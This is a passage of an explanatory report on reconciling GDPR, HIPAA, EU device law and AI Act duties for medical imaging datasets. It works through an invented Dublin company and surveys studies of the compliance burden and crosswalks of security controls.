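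If the company justifies keeping the 12 entries, it should move them to a separate store that the training team can't open. According to the EDPB, some organisations apply the exceptions automatically without examining each request, and one applied its longest retention period to everything it held. The EDPB praises organisations that keep a "data deletion matrix", which lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period.

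The description of version 2 needs care because teams often record a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, to prove that nobody has changed it. The hospital still has the original X-rays, so if the company's files match them, it could recalculate the fingerprints of Maes's files and link them to her. The company should therefore delete those fingerprints too. Her original X-rays stay in her hospital chart because Belgian law requires hospitals to keep patient records for at least 30 years.

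Deletion also has to reach copies that are easy to overlook. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, observe that it often misses caches, old training sets and features calculated from the data. A team that searches for similar X-rays will have stored a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each image. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that some databases only hide an embedding when a user deletes it, and that the hidden embedding can still be reconstructed. The paper proposes encrypting the embeddings and destroying the keys.

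Removing Maes from the model is the hardest part. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026), which covers software that processes documents, sets out five levels of deletion, starting with the original file. Removing facts from a model's parameters is the fourth, and current systems rarely get past the second. "Machine unlearning" tries to remove the influence of particular training examples. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes it as promising and reports that European regulators are looking into it. Training the next model from scratch on version 3, without Maes, is more reliable. Until that model replaces the current one, the company depends on its evidence that the current one is anonymous.

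A patient in Ohio has no right to erasure under HIPAA, but she could send the company a request under the GDPR. The company has no key linking the Ohio X-rays to patients, and the GDPR doesn't require it to identify patients just to answer requests. It has to act only if she supplies enough information to identify her own images.

### Tracing a label without a name

Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the company to know where its data came from, and device rules require it to be able to trace errors to their cause. But privacy law encourages removing anything that links an image to a person.

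Suppose a radiologist doubts the label on an X-ray from Ohio. A later CT scan would settle the matter, but the company doesn't know who the patient is. It sends the record's code to the hospital, which looks up the patient, reads the CT report and replies "small collapsed lung, left side". The company corrects the label and records the hospital's reply without ever learning the patient's name. HIPAA's rules on coded records allow this, as long as the reply is also de-identified.

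The same method works for the radiologists in Hyderabad, who also have privacy rights. The contractor gives each one a number and keeps the list of names. If radiologist 07 turns out to have misread the instructions, the company can recheck all of 07's work, and an auditor can visit the contractor to confirm that 07 is qualified.

Neither set of rules requires the company to know a patient's name, so the two don't contradict each other. But the company can't have a dataset that is both traceable to patients and anonymous to everyone. As long as a key exists in Ghent, the Ghent X-rays are personal data at least for the hospital, and without the key no one could fulfil Maes's request.

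A team that gets American records under an ethics board's waiver must have a plan to destroy identifiers at the earliest opportunity. The Privacy Rule lets the team keep them if there is a health or research justification or if another law requires it. The team should ask the board to agree to any exception at the start, since explaining it after the destruction date is much harder.

Traceability can also fail if the hospital merges, changes its record system or loses the one person who knew where the key was. The contract should state who holds the key, for how long, and who takes it over afterwards.

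### Showing that the data represents patients

Both the FDA and Article 10 expect the company to check whether its software works for different kinds of patient, but under the GDPR the company can't collect patients' ethnicity just because it might be useful.

HIPAA is less of an obstacle than teams often expect, because Safe Harbor's list of identifiers doesn't include sex or ethnicity. Expert determination can be more restrictive. Suppose the smallest group in the Oregon data is 12 men in their sixties, which puts the highest re-identification risk at one in 12, or 8.3%. If the hospital adds ethnicity and the group splits into nine, two and one, the highest risk rises to 100%. The usual solution is to keep ethnicity in a separate file that only the people testing for bias can open, since the labellers don't need it.

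In Europe, an exemption in Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act resolves most of the conflict. Besides meeting the conditions on necessity, access and deletion, the company must pseudonymise the data, use technical means to limit its reuse, and explain in its GDPR records why other data wouldn't be enough.

Other parties may not have access to the sensitive data, yet a notified body has a right to full access to the training and test data. The Act doesn't explain how to reconcile these rules. The company could give the notified body the subgroup results and let it inspect the underlying file on the company's premises, but it should agree on this with the notified body before the assessment.

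Article 4a also makes later models harder to test for bias, because the company must delete the patients' ethnicity once it has corrected the bias. Suppose the software found 47 of 50 collapsed lungs in one ethnic group. After the deletion, the company can keep that result, but it can't test next year's model on the same group. It can argue that it hasn't finished correcting bias while it is still releasing new models, although a regulator might see that as an excuse to keep the data indefinitely. Asking a few hundred patients for fresh consent before each major release would be safer but more expensive.

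Many European hospitals don't record ethnicity, so the hospitals in Ghent and Porto may have no ethnicity data to share. The American X-rays can show whether the software performs worse for Black patients in Ohio, Texas and Oregon, but they are weaker evidence of how it performs for other groups elsewhere, for example patients of North African origin in Ghent.

### Collecting enough cases of something rare

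Under the GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Teams tend to forget "adequate". If the company needs 100 X-rays to test its software properly, using only ten breaks the principle, as using more than necessary would.

Suppose a severely curved spine makes a collapsed lung harder to see. About 1% of the patients have such a spine, and 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung. If the two are unrelated, one X-ray in 5,000 shows both. To get 100 such X-rays by random sampling, the company would need about 500,000 X-rays, ten times as many as it has.

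The company could instead ask the hospitals to search their own records and send only the 100 X-rays that show both, plus 400 from patients with curved spines and healthy lungs to measure false alarms. It would then receive 500 X-rays instead of 500,000. Data minimisation and good test design lead to the same answer here because the hospitals do the searching.

The company should put the calculation in its data protection impact assessment. If the software finds 90 of the 100 collapsed lungs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%. If it finds nine of only ten, the interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to be much use to a doctor. The assessment would show a regulator why the company needs 100 X-rays, but the regulator would probably be right to question 10,000.

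### Correcting a version that must not change

Device rules require the company to know exactly which data it used for the model it sells, so it freezes version 2. But the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets patients demand corrections.

Suppose all three radiologists labelled a Porto patient's X-ray normal, but a CT scan shows that the patient had a small collapsed lung. As with the mislabelled vial, the right label goes into the next version and the old one stays in the frozen version, here marked as superseded. The old label accurately records what the radiologists chose and what the model was trained on, and the patient's current record is now correct. The UK's data protection regulator takes the same approach to medical files, where a mistaken diagnosis can stay if the file makes clear that it was mistaken.

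Erasing data damages a frozen version more than correcting data does, because the company can no longer retrain exactly the same model. It should keep the trained model file and the training logs. These matter more to an investigation than the ability to retrain, because retraining might produce a slightly different model even with the same data.

A conflict with a contract is easier to avoid but harder to fix once it happens. If the Texas hospital's licence requires the company to delete all the hospital's X-rays within 30 days of the contract ending, the company could lose a third of its test set while its software is still in use. The device rules don't cancel the contract. The company should have negotiated a clause that lets it keep the test X-rays in a closed archive for as long as it sells the product and for ten years afterwards.

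After a serious incident, the AI Act and EU device law briefly conflict. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the AI Act forbids a provider to alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation until it has told the authorities about the incident. EU device law requires a manufacturer to correct a faulty device immediately. The company can satisfy both by switching off the faulty feature, keeping an exact copy of the model and data, and reporting the incident before it retrains anything.

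### One breach and its deadlines

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 June, the company discovers that an intruder has copied files from its servers. The files include X-rays of 650 Oregon patients, with their names, which the company had not yet de-identified, and coded X-rays of 900 patients from Ghent.

The company is the controller for its copies of the Ghent X-rays, so under the GDPR it has 72 hours to tell Ireland's data protection authority about the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The intruder doesn't have the key, so the company could argue that the risk is low, but it would have to document the argument and might be wrong. If the risk to patients is high, it must also tell them without undue delay.

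For the Oregon X-rays, the company is a business associate. Under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), it must tell the hospital about a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 calendar days at most. The hospital has the same limits for telling the patients. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, HHS says the time runs from when the organisation first knows of the incident, not from the end of its investigation.

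Under HIPAA alone, the company could in theory wait until 31 July to tell the hospital, and the hospital could then wait until 29 September to report the breach. But the company is also a processor under the GDPR, so it must tell the hospital without undue delay. If it does so on 2 June, the hospital's deadline is 1 August. If the company is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days started on 1 June, so its deadline is 31 July. Because the breach affects more than 500 people in one state, the hospital must tell the local media as well as the patients and HHS. If the breach had affected fewer than 500 patients, the hospital could have reported it to HHS in a yearly list.

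So far, device regulators have no role. Then on 15 June the company finds that the intruder also changed some labels in April, before the company trained the version now on sale. The software has since missed a collapsed lung in a patient in Lisbon, who needed emergency surgery.

| Deadline | Rule | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June, 9 a.m. | GDPR, 72 hours | Irish data protection authority |
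| 30 June | EU device law, 15 days | Portuguese device authority |
| 15 July | FDA device reporting, 30 days | FDA |
| 1 August | HIPAA, 60 days | Oregon patients, HHS and local media |

The 15 days apply because the company had foreseen the risk of a missed collapsed lung. A death or an unanticipated serious injury would shorten the period to 10 days, and a serious threat to public health would shorten it to two. The FDA requires reports of injuries abroad if the same device is sold in the United States. It allows five working days for the report if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

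The AI Act will add its own reporting requirements. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the general limit as 15 days, or 10 if the system may have caused a death. But for medical devices, Taylor Wessing explains, the draft guidance would limit AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental rights. The company therefore wouldn't have to report the Lisbon patient's case to European authorities twice, but it might have to report separately if it found that the software consistently missed collapsed lungs in one ethnic group.

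The GDPR deadline for reporting breaches may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. National governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They also want longer deadlines, but no obligation has changed yet, according to Diario Sabemos' Spanish analysis, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they would keep the current definition of personal data and have each country run its own entry point for incident reports, instead of the single EU portal the Commission wanted. The European Parliament still has to settle its position before negotiations can start.

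### The same word in different rules

Some disagreements between teams come from vocabulary, because the company's engineers, privacy lawyer and device specialist can all use the same word correctly and mean different things.

| Word | Who uses it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | AI developers; the AI Act, for "validation data" | Tuning a model before the final test |
| | FDA; ISO 13485 | Showing that the device works for its intended users |
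| | GMP | Showing with documented tests that software or a process does its job |
| Incident | HIPAA Security Rule | Any attempted or successful unauthorised access to information, or interference with a system |
| | EU device law | A malfunction or similar problem with a device on the market |
| | AI Act, for "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights |
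| Anonymous | Many engineers | Without names |
| | GDPR | Nobody could reasonably identify the person |

The AI Act uses "validation" in two ways. It refers to validation data, and it also requires companies to validate the accuracy and robustness of the finished system. Mondaq's *EU new guidance on the interplay between medical device regulations* advises device makers to treat this second kind of validation as a complement to the clinical evidence that device law requires. Good results on validation data therefore do not meet the pre-release validation requirements of either law.

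The word "anonymous" causes more serious mistakes. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a server for collecting mammograms called the Secure Medical Anonymiser for Research Trials, but by their own account it pseudonymises the images. A manager who knew only the name might wrongly conclude that the GDPR no longer applied.

The GDPR and HIPAA even define "breach" differently. If an engineer accidentally deletes the only copy of 2,000 labels, the company may have a personal data breach under the GDPR, which covers accidental loss. The same accident wouldn't trigger HIPAA's notification rule, because HIPAA defines a breach as unauthorised acquisition, access, use or disclosure.

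The company's contract with the contractor in Hyderabad should therefore list the events that matter, such as a stolen login, a lost file, or a batch of labels that somebody changed without approval, rather than rely on any of the legal terms. If it only required the contractor to "report any incident within 24 hours", HIPAA's definition would cover every failed attempt to guess a password, while the device definition would cover nothing, since the contractor doesn't have a device on the market.

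## What is known about the burden on dataset teams

The invented company in Dublin could reconcile nearly all of its duties, but only because somebody there knew what they were and had time to act on them. Many real dataset teams have nobody in that position. In interviews and surveys, people who do this work agree fairly well on what goes wrong. Few people have measured how many hours or how much money compliance takes, and those who publish estimates usually have a stake in the result.

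### What practitioners describe

Between April and December 2025, Wang, Groth and two co-authors at the University of Amsterdam interviewed 14 people in the EU about data quality under the GDPR and the AI Act. Ten had technical jobs, five of them wholly or partly in finance, and four did compliance work in the audit industry. Only one worked in health care, on models that predict disease. The researchers asked about real projects, and also what each person's team would do in invented situations, such as finding a promising dataset with unclear origins, because people can answer such questions without accusing their employer of anything.

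A data scientist at a large bank spent weeks every year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. The same person joked that recreating a dataset's lineage, its recorded path from the source to the finished model, would mean they had to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools". An engineer said their team drew lineage diagrams only "when something goes wrong". If a regulator asked for evidence, the team could show what it had tested last month but not every step before that.

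The participant in health care said that the people who prepare data for the modelling team "don't always know what actually matters for the model". In a hospital, for example, they might drop the field for slice thickness because no doctor reads it, even though a nodule detector may depend on it. The modelling team is then responsible for data with flaws it can't see.

People were unsure who was responsible for what. A data analyst at a transport company had expected the lawyers to review certain procedures, but said "Legal thought we were controlling it." A compliance specialist described teams that got their first design approved and then felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review. A dataset team that works this way could add scans from a new hospital without asking whether its patients had agreed.

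One data scientist also worried about deletion and didn't know how to remove a person's data from calculated features or old training sets when retraining was "expensive or infeasible".

Participants also described pressure to cut corners. A machine learning engineer in retail might try a dataset of doubtful origin "just to see if it helps", while others said they would block it until someone had established a lawful basis. Two participants complained that AI assistants could summarise code but couldn't keep the documentation up to date. AI agents have improved a lot since 2025, so this may no longer be true.

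These studies describe the problems well but are poor evidence of how common they are. The researchers found participants through their own networks and at industry events, and most were men at large companies. The researchers also chose people with some experience of compliance, so an ordinary team may know less. They relied on what people told them and couldn't inspect anyone's systems. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems hadn't taken effect, so comments about them were partly predictions. Nobody asked about HIPAA, device law or GMP, and we can't infer much from a 200-page report at a bank about how much a hospital has to write.

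### Similar complaints before the AI Act

*Ground Truth Or Dare* (Zając, Avlona and colleagues, 2023) draws on extensive work in three health technology organisations to study how teams decide what the labels will be before labelling begins. Regulation was one of five influences on those decisions. The others were the setting in which people make and use the data, commercial and operational pressure, different ideas of what counts as knowledge, and the limits of labelling itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people construct reference labels, adds that such influences limit how responsible the resulting AI can be.

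Regulation can change a dataset's design without leaving any paperwork, so the effect is easy to miss. For example, a team may want to label chest scans by whether the patient developed cancer within two years. If its permission doesn't cover later records, it may settle for a radiologist's opinion on the day of the scan. That dataset is easier to get approved, but it is a worse guide to which patients developed cancer.

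For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets meant to be fair, mostly of images or text. Few of the problems were specific to medicine, but one person had worked on a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law prevented its release. Another described "a big learning curve" in finding out what the team could store, and hired an intellectual property lawyer, which many teams can't afford to do.

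Caution about the law sometimes made the data worse. To avoid copyright trouble, some teams stored only the web addresses of images and lost part of the dataset whenever a link broke. Other burdens had little to do with regulation. One curator offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label radiology data and still struggled to hire them.

Stanford researchers interviewed 20 creators of health datasets in 2022 and 2023, and 15 of them had handled research ethics approval themselves. One had old heart scans from patients who had never been asked about sharing, and went back to an ethics committee with a full set of safeguards. Getting the committee's approval took a lot of work but probably saved more work later, because other researchers could then apply for the data without seeking separate ethics approval for every project. Another participant felt that years of cleaning and sharing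 data had damaged their career, because universities reward the people who publish papers with it.

### How many developers know the rules

Researchers at Nanyang Technological University surveyed 122 medical AI developers in Singapore, China, Hong Kong, the UK and elsewhere. According to NTU Singapore's *Gap in AI regulation awareness among developers raises potential concerns*, 57% were aware of at least one regulatory framework for medical AI. Senior developers and those outside universities knew of more frameworks than junior and academic developers did.

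The researchers also found that 67% of the developers' organisations hadn't adopted any framework. HLTH's *Many Medical AI Developers in Asia and the UK Lack Regulatory Awareness* (2026) reports that the most widely used framework was Singapore's guidelines on AI in health care, which 18% of respondents had put into practice. Developers found compliance complex and time-consuming, though most accepted that they should be responsible for what they build.

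The 67% doesn't mean two-thirds of these organisations were breaking the law. Singapore's guidelines are advice, and a hospital in Shanghai has little reason to adopt the EU's AI Act. Some developers may not know what their employer has adopted. Even if the 122 had been a random sample, the 57% would have a margin of error of about nine points. The result is still worrying because a developer who has never heard of a rule can't tell when a change to the dataset breaks it.

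Developers in organisations that had adopted a framework were more familiar with the rules. A single survey can't show whether adoption teaches people the rules or whether organisations whose staff already know the rules are more likely to adopt a framework.

### Five years of a Belgian brain tumour project

*Unlocking Health Data for Research* (Van Scharen, Cruyt and colleagues, 2025) describes the first five years of TumorScope, a Belgian project on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Surgeons took samples from several parts of each tumour and recorded exactly where each came from. The team wanted to link the samples' genetics to the patient's scans, tissue images and medical record, and train a predictive model on the linked data.

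The scans, tissue images, genetic data and medical records sat in separate systems under separate managers. An administrator coded the scans, while the genetics staff replaced their sample numbers by hand. The team had no shared key, and the hospital had no central register linking the collections, so the team couldn't tell that, for example, patient 17 in one collection was patient 203 in another. The ethics committee's approval didn't solve this.

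The team therefore postponed linking the data and split the project. One researcher worked on images and another on genetics, using public databases. The genetic model did well on independent test data, but Van Scharen and colleagues think the hospital's own data might have improved it. Public collections usually had one biopsy per patient and didn't show where in the tumour it came from, so they couldn't replace what the surgeons had recorded.

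Legal caution also slowed the project. Interdisciplinary teams often lack a lawyer, so doctors and engineers interpret the GDPR themselves and may read it more strictly than necessary, for example by deciding that even authorised colleagues must be physically unable to take a screenshot. Van Scharen and colleagues also observed that teams tend to try to remove every risk in the data protection impact assessment before sharing anything, although the GDPR allows acceptable risks to remain.

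Under Belgian criminal law, a person who discloses a patient's confidential information without authority can go to prison for one to three years. Some experts argue that a legal basis under the GDPR doesn't lift this duty of medical secrecy. Data engineers aren't automatically bound by the duty, so on that view they shouldn't see identifiable records, even though the hospital hires them to remove the identifiers. Old research contracts with drug companies also limited the reuse of some records.

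Van Scharen and colleagues conclude that the result was "not so much legal obstruction as inertia". Departments disagreed about who was in charge, and nobody wanted to be the one who released the data. A data manager with authority over all the collections could have given each patient one code, and the law didn't forbid that.

This is the team's own account of one project, based on conversations with the people involved. It doesn't show how many months each obstacle added, and there is no similar project under lighter rules to compare it with. I find its conclusion persuasive mainly because the team had a strong incentive to blame the law but put much of the blame on their own institutions.

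### Two hours or 12,700

The best-known dispute about how much work compliance takes concerns proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule, which HHS doesn't expect to finalise before July 2027. HHS estimated that an organisation would need two hours for the new yearly audit of its own compliance. The EHR Association calculated that one developer of health record software would need more than 12,700 hours to comply with the changes, and complained that HHS had counted none of those hours.

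| | HHS | EHR Association |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2 hours | More than 12,700 hours |
| Work it covers | One organisation's yearly audit | One software developer's whole effort to comply |
| Who made it | The regulator, which has to justify its proposal | The trade body of the companies that would do the work |

The two figures measure different things, so the 6,000-fold difference between them is not a disagreement. HHS's two-hour figure does not cover compliance with the whole rule, which HHS estimated would cost the health sector about $9 billion in the first year.

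Two hours still looks far too low for an audit. The company with 60,000 chest scans has 40 outside labellers, and at three minutes per account, checking whether each can export files would take the full two hours, leaving no time for backups, contracts or the training servers.

At 1,800 working hours a year, 12,700 hours is about seven people working full time for a year. That may be realistic for a company whose software runs in hundreds of hospitals, but it can't simply be scaled down for a labelling firm with one server. The figure also comes from an organisation that wants HHS to change the rule. A small dataset team can't use either estimate to work out how much time to set aside. A team that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for example, does internal audits anyway and would need less extra time than one starting from nothing.

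### Small firms, universities and contractors

Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, reviewed 70 studies published between 2018 and 2025 and collected 261 reported problems. Problems with the regulatory framework, including overlap between device law and the AI Act, appeared in 62 studies, more than any other kind. Data problems, including the high cost of collecting and preparing data, appeared in 45.

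Several of the studies argue that the load falls hardest on start-ups and other small companies, mostly because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small budget. If the documents for one device cost any company €300,000, they would take 30% of the yearly budget of a start-up that spends €1 million, but only 0.03% for a company that spends €1 billion. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff similarly argues that rules covering a product's whole life are raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market for health care AI.

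Fines can also frighten small companies more. The transport company analyst told Wang and Groth that a large GDPR fine would probably bankrupt the company. This is possible in theory because the GDPR's €20 million limit applies even to companies that earn less than that in a year, though authorities must keep fines proportionate.

In large organisations, the problem can instead be that data lineage is spread across many tools. The data scientist who had to trace it through seven tools worked at a bank with more than 10,000 employees. In a start-up, one engineer may know the whole lineage, which makes it quick to trace until that engineer leaves. Semedo and colleagues also note that small organisations can change their procedures faster than large ones.

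Their review counts how often authors raise a problem, not how much it costs. Almost nine in ten of the studies had an author at a university, but fewer than one in five had one at a medical device organisation. If academics write more about overlap than about the price of labelling, the count will reflect that.

Academic groups seem to face some of both problems. They have few people, like a start-up, but work inside a hospital or university with many departments, as in the Belgian project. They are also less aware of the rules, according to the Singapore survey, and their grants often end while they are still responsible for the data. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that no organisation wants to keep paying every year to maintain a dataset.

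There is less evidence about contractors than about any other group. None of Wang and Groth's participants had labelling as their main job, and Zhao and colleagues spoke to people who hire labellers. Yet a labelling firm may have to satisfy every customer's version of the same requirement. If ten hospitals each send a yearly security questionnaire that takes 15 hours, the firm spends 150 hours a year describing the same controls. The yearly expert certification proposed for the Security Rule would add to this work.

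On 9 September 2026 the FTC reduced the burden on some app developers by withdrawing a 2021 policy statement that had extended its breach notification rule to many health apps and devices outside HIPAA, as the law firm Saul Ewing explains in *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*. State laws such as Washington's still apply to these developers.

### What the rules prevent

One argument for the rules is that data breaches are expensive. According to Saul Ewing, IBM studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach in health care cost $6.64 million, more than in any other industry and about a third more than the average across all industries. Of the organisations studied, 53% hadn't encrypted their sensitive data both in storage and in transit, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had.

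These figures show that breaches are expensive, but not that regulation makes them rarer. Every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, so there is no comparison group without one. American health care has had security rules for two decades and still has very costly breaches, although hospitals would be attractive targets under any rules. Regulation also adds to the cost, because a company has to pay to notify patients and may be fined.

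A settlement from September 2026 shows more clearly what the rules require. In January 2020, Ambry Genetics, a genetic testing company, discovered that an attacker had used a phishing message to get into an employee's email account. The breach exposed the information of up to 225,370 people. HHS concluded that the company may have failed to analyse its risks properly, close accounts when staff no longer needed them, and give each user a separate identity. Ambry agreed to pay $700,000, about $3 per person, and follow a two-year corrective plan.

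Most of those measures are cheap. Separate logins might not have stopped the phishing, but they make it much easier to find out what an intruder opened. For a small dataset team, the measures that matter most after a leak, which don't include the 200-page report, are often among the least expensive.

HHS estimated that its Security Rule proposal would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. That seems achievable if many organisations still don't encrypt their data. But if the true cost were twice HHS's estimate, the reduction would also have to be about twice as large.

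Most of the practitioners Wang and Groth interviewed said that audits, legal duties and the fear of fines drove their work on data quality. They also described this work as invisible and unrewarded, so without the rules their teams would probably do less of it. Some would refuse a dataset with unclear origins, and they can cite the law to a manager who wants it.

More documentation doesn't necessarily mean better data. A team that writes its lineage report the week before an audit may satisfy the auditor without correcting any labels. Semedo and colleagues report that there is still little evidence that the EU's approach will make AI medical devices safe and effective. Researchers could test whether a rule improves data by comparing label errors or subgroup results in similar datasets before and after it takes effect. Article 10 takes effect later for medical devices, which gives researchers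 until August 2028 to collect baseline figures.

### The cost of overlap itself

Companies often describe overlapping rules as expensive, but none of these studies separates the cost of the overlap from the cost of each rule on its own. The interviews and the Belgian account don't report the hours spent on each law, and the Security Rule estimates cover only that rule.

Suppose that documenting a dataset takes 300 hours under the GDPR alone and 400 hours under the AI Act alone. A team subject to both might spend 550 hours, because 150 hours of work on sources and safeguards served both laws. Another team might spend 800 hours, because its lawyers and engineers wrote separate documents and then needed 100 hours to reconcile them. Both teams would report overlapping rules, but the overlap added work only for the second. A team's organisation may affect its workload as much as the laws' requirements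 do.

This is hard to measure because few medical dataset teams are subject to only one regime, so researchers have few such teams to use for comparison. A team could get part of the answer by recording the hours it spends on each document and which rules require it. If it writes the same description of its data sources for the FDA, a notified body and a customer, the hours spent on the second and third versions are duplicated work.

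EU lawmakers are deciding whether to move medical devices out of most of the AI Act, partly to spare manufacturers this duplicated work, but they have no reliable estimate of how many hours it takes.

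## How teams keep track of many overlapping rules

A dataset team can avoid much duplicated work with a crosswalk, a table that matches each control to the clauses it helps satisfy in every law or standard. The team implements each control once, keeps one record of it, and shows that record to whoever asks. Building a crosswalk takes some effort, and a careless one can hide gaps.

### From a list of laws to a list of controls

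The Dublin company with the collapsed-lung software would start by listing the laws and standards that apply and why each one does. The HIPAA Security Rule applies because the company holds identifiable X-rays from Oregon. Once it has de-identified all of them and deleted the originals, that reason no longer holds, and the company can stop applying the rule to new work. If the list didn't include the reason, staff would be reluctant to remove the rule.

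The company then breaks each regime into requirements that somebody can check, and enters them in a register.

| Source | What the company does | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Compares patients' ages and scanner makes with those at the hospitals it will sell to | Signed comparison for each dataset version | From 2 August 2028, and may change |
| GDPR, Article 17 | Answers erasure requests within a month | Log of requests and replies | In force |
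| HIPAA Security Rule | Lists every place that holds identifiable Oregon X-rays, including backups | Dated list | In force, with a revision proposed |
| Texas hospital's licence | Reviews every month who can open the hospital's X-rays | Signed account list | Until the contract ends |

Article 10 doesn't mention scanner brands. The comparison is the company's own interpretation, so the register should record who chose it and why. Otherwise, the next compliance officer may mistake it for a legal requirement.

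Next, the company merges overlapping requirements. Two requirements can share a control if one action on the same data produces evidence that both checkers would accept. Similar wording isn't enough, because HIPAA requires security training and ISO 13485 requires competent staff, but completing a phishing course isn't evidence that a radiologist can recognise a collapsed lung.

Each control then needs an owner. ISO/IEC (2022), in its guidance on the ISO/IEC 27001 controls, recommends naming an owner when an asset is created or acquired, and a new one when the owner leaves or changes jobs. Owners can delegate the work but remain accountable for it. The guidance also recommends that different people request, approve and set up access. Small organisations may find this difficult and can rely more on logs and supervision.

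The owner collects the evidence while doing the work and files it where it can be used to answer any auditor's request. Someone also has to check the register's status column, perhaps monthly, and whenever a regulator publishes a final text. When a rule changes, the team uses the crosswalk to find which controls to review.

### One row of a crosswalk

Suppose a control requires that every quarter the dataset's owner checks everyone who can open, change or export it, has unneeded access removed, and signs the result.

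In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) criticize many mappings for showing that two requirements are related but not how. Their method, written for the US standards agency NIST, classifies a requirement as a subset of another, a superset of it, equal to it, overlapping with it, or unrelated to it. The table applies this method to the quarterly review, judging each clause by its purpose.

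| Clause | What it requires | The review is | What the review leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A 5.18 | Granting, reviewing, changing and removing access under the company's own policy | A subset | The policy, and how people get access |
| HIPAA Security Rule, §164.308(a)(4)(ii)(C) | Procedures to establish, document, review and change each user's access | A subset | Procedures for granting access |
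| GDPR, Article 32(1)(d) | Regular testing of whether security measures work | A subset | Tests of encryption, backups and other measures |
| 21 CFR Part 11, §11.10(d) and §11.300(b) | Limiting systems to authorised people; periodic checks of user names and passwords | Overlapping | The technical limits, and password checks |
| ISO 13485, clause 4.2.5 | Keeping quality records secure, intact and retrievable | Overlapping | Storage, retrieval, retention and disposal |

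The review doesn't fully satisfy any of the five clauses, so the last column is the most useful because it shows what else the company has to do.

None of the clauses requires a quarterly review either, and the HIPAA measure is currently addressable, not required. The NIST guide *Implementing the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) Security Rule* (Marron, 2024) suggests reviewing access regularly and keeping a log of the reviews and the resulting decisions. If HHS's proposed revision makes the measure compulsory, the company would only have to change the measure's status in its register.

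A useful record for 1 October would include the account list as the system exported it, the dataset version, the owner's decision on each account, and the date each unneeded account was removed. If a radiologist left the contractor in August and the account still works, the owner should also check whether anyone has used it since, because any such use could lead to a breach investigation.

### Hours saved, and how to lose them again

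Suppose 60 accounts can open the dataset. If checking each account takes three minutes and preparing and writing up the review takes an hour, a review takes four hours. Reviewing access separately for each of five regimes every quarter would take 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 hours a year. One shared quarterly review might need an extra hour to record details for all five regimes, for a total of 4 × 5 = 20 hours a year.

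Few companies would do five. If three departments each ran their own, the total would be 48 hours, and sharing would save 28. Building and updating the crosswalk also takes time, so a team subject to only one or two regimes may save very little.

A Texas hospital wants monthly account reviews, but only 12 of the team's 60 accounts can open its X-rays. The simplest response is to apply the strictest schedule, monthly, to all 60 accounts.

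| Approach | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Five separate quarterly reviews | 80 |
| One shared quarterly review, ignoring the Texas contract | 20 |
| One shared monthly review of all 60 accounts | 60 |
| Shared quarterly review, plus the 12 Texas accounts in the other eight months | 33 |

Adopting the strictest version takes 27 hours more than handling the Texas accounts separately. It can also remove useful data. If the company applied Safe Harbor to every X-ray, it would lose the exact dates it needs to study how quickly a lung collapses again after treatment. Neither expert determination nor the GDPR necessarily requires removing those dates.

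The strictest version of a rule makes sense when it adds almost no work or expense, as with separate logins or encryption. If a stricter rule takes staff time or removes information, the company should first find out how many accounts or records it covers.

### Official mappings

Companies can start from published mappings between the rules. HHS's *Addressing Gaps in Cybersecurity* announced a mapping in February 2016 between the HIPAA Security Rule and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks. Marron's guide comes with newer mappings to the framework and to NIST's much longer catalogue of controls. That catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also has a mapping to ISO/IEC 27001. NIST also runs a programme that collects mappings by outside experts and displays them in one place.

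Private groups also publish comparisons. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-66 R2* (2026) uses the five relationships to compare an industry control set with Marron's guide. A company that relies on it is working from a comparison with guidance on the HIPAA Security Rule, not with the rule itself.

Unofficial scores from Open Security Architecture give a rough idea of how much the texts overlap. Its *HIPAA Security Rule — SP 800-53 Coverage* rates 52 of 63 HIPAA clauses (83%) as fully covered by NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and its *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage* rates 78 of 117 ISO 27001 clauses (67%) as fully covered. A clause counts as fully covered if it scores 85% or more, so even these clauses may have gaps.

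### Why a mapping doesn't prove equivalence

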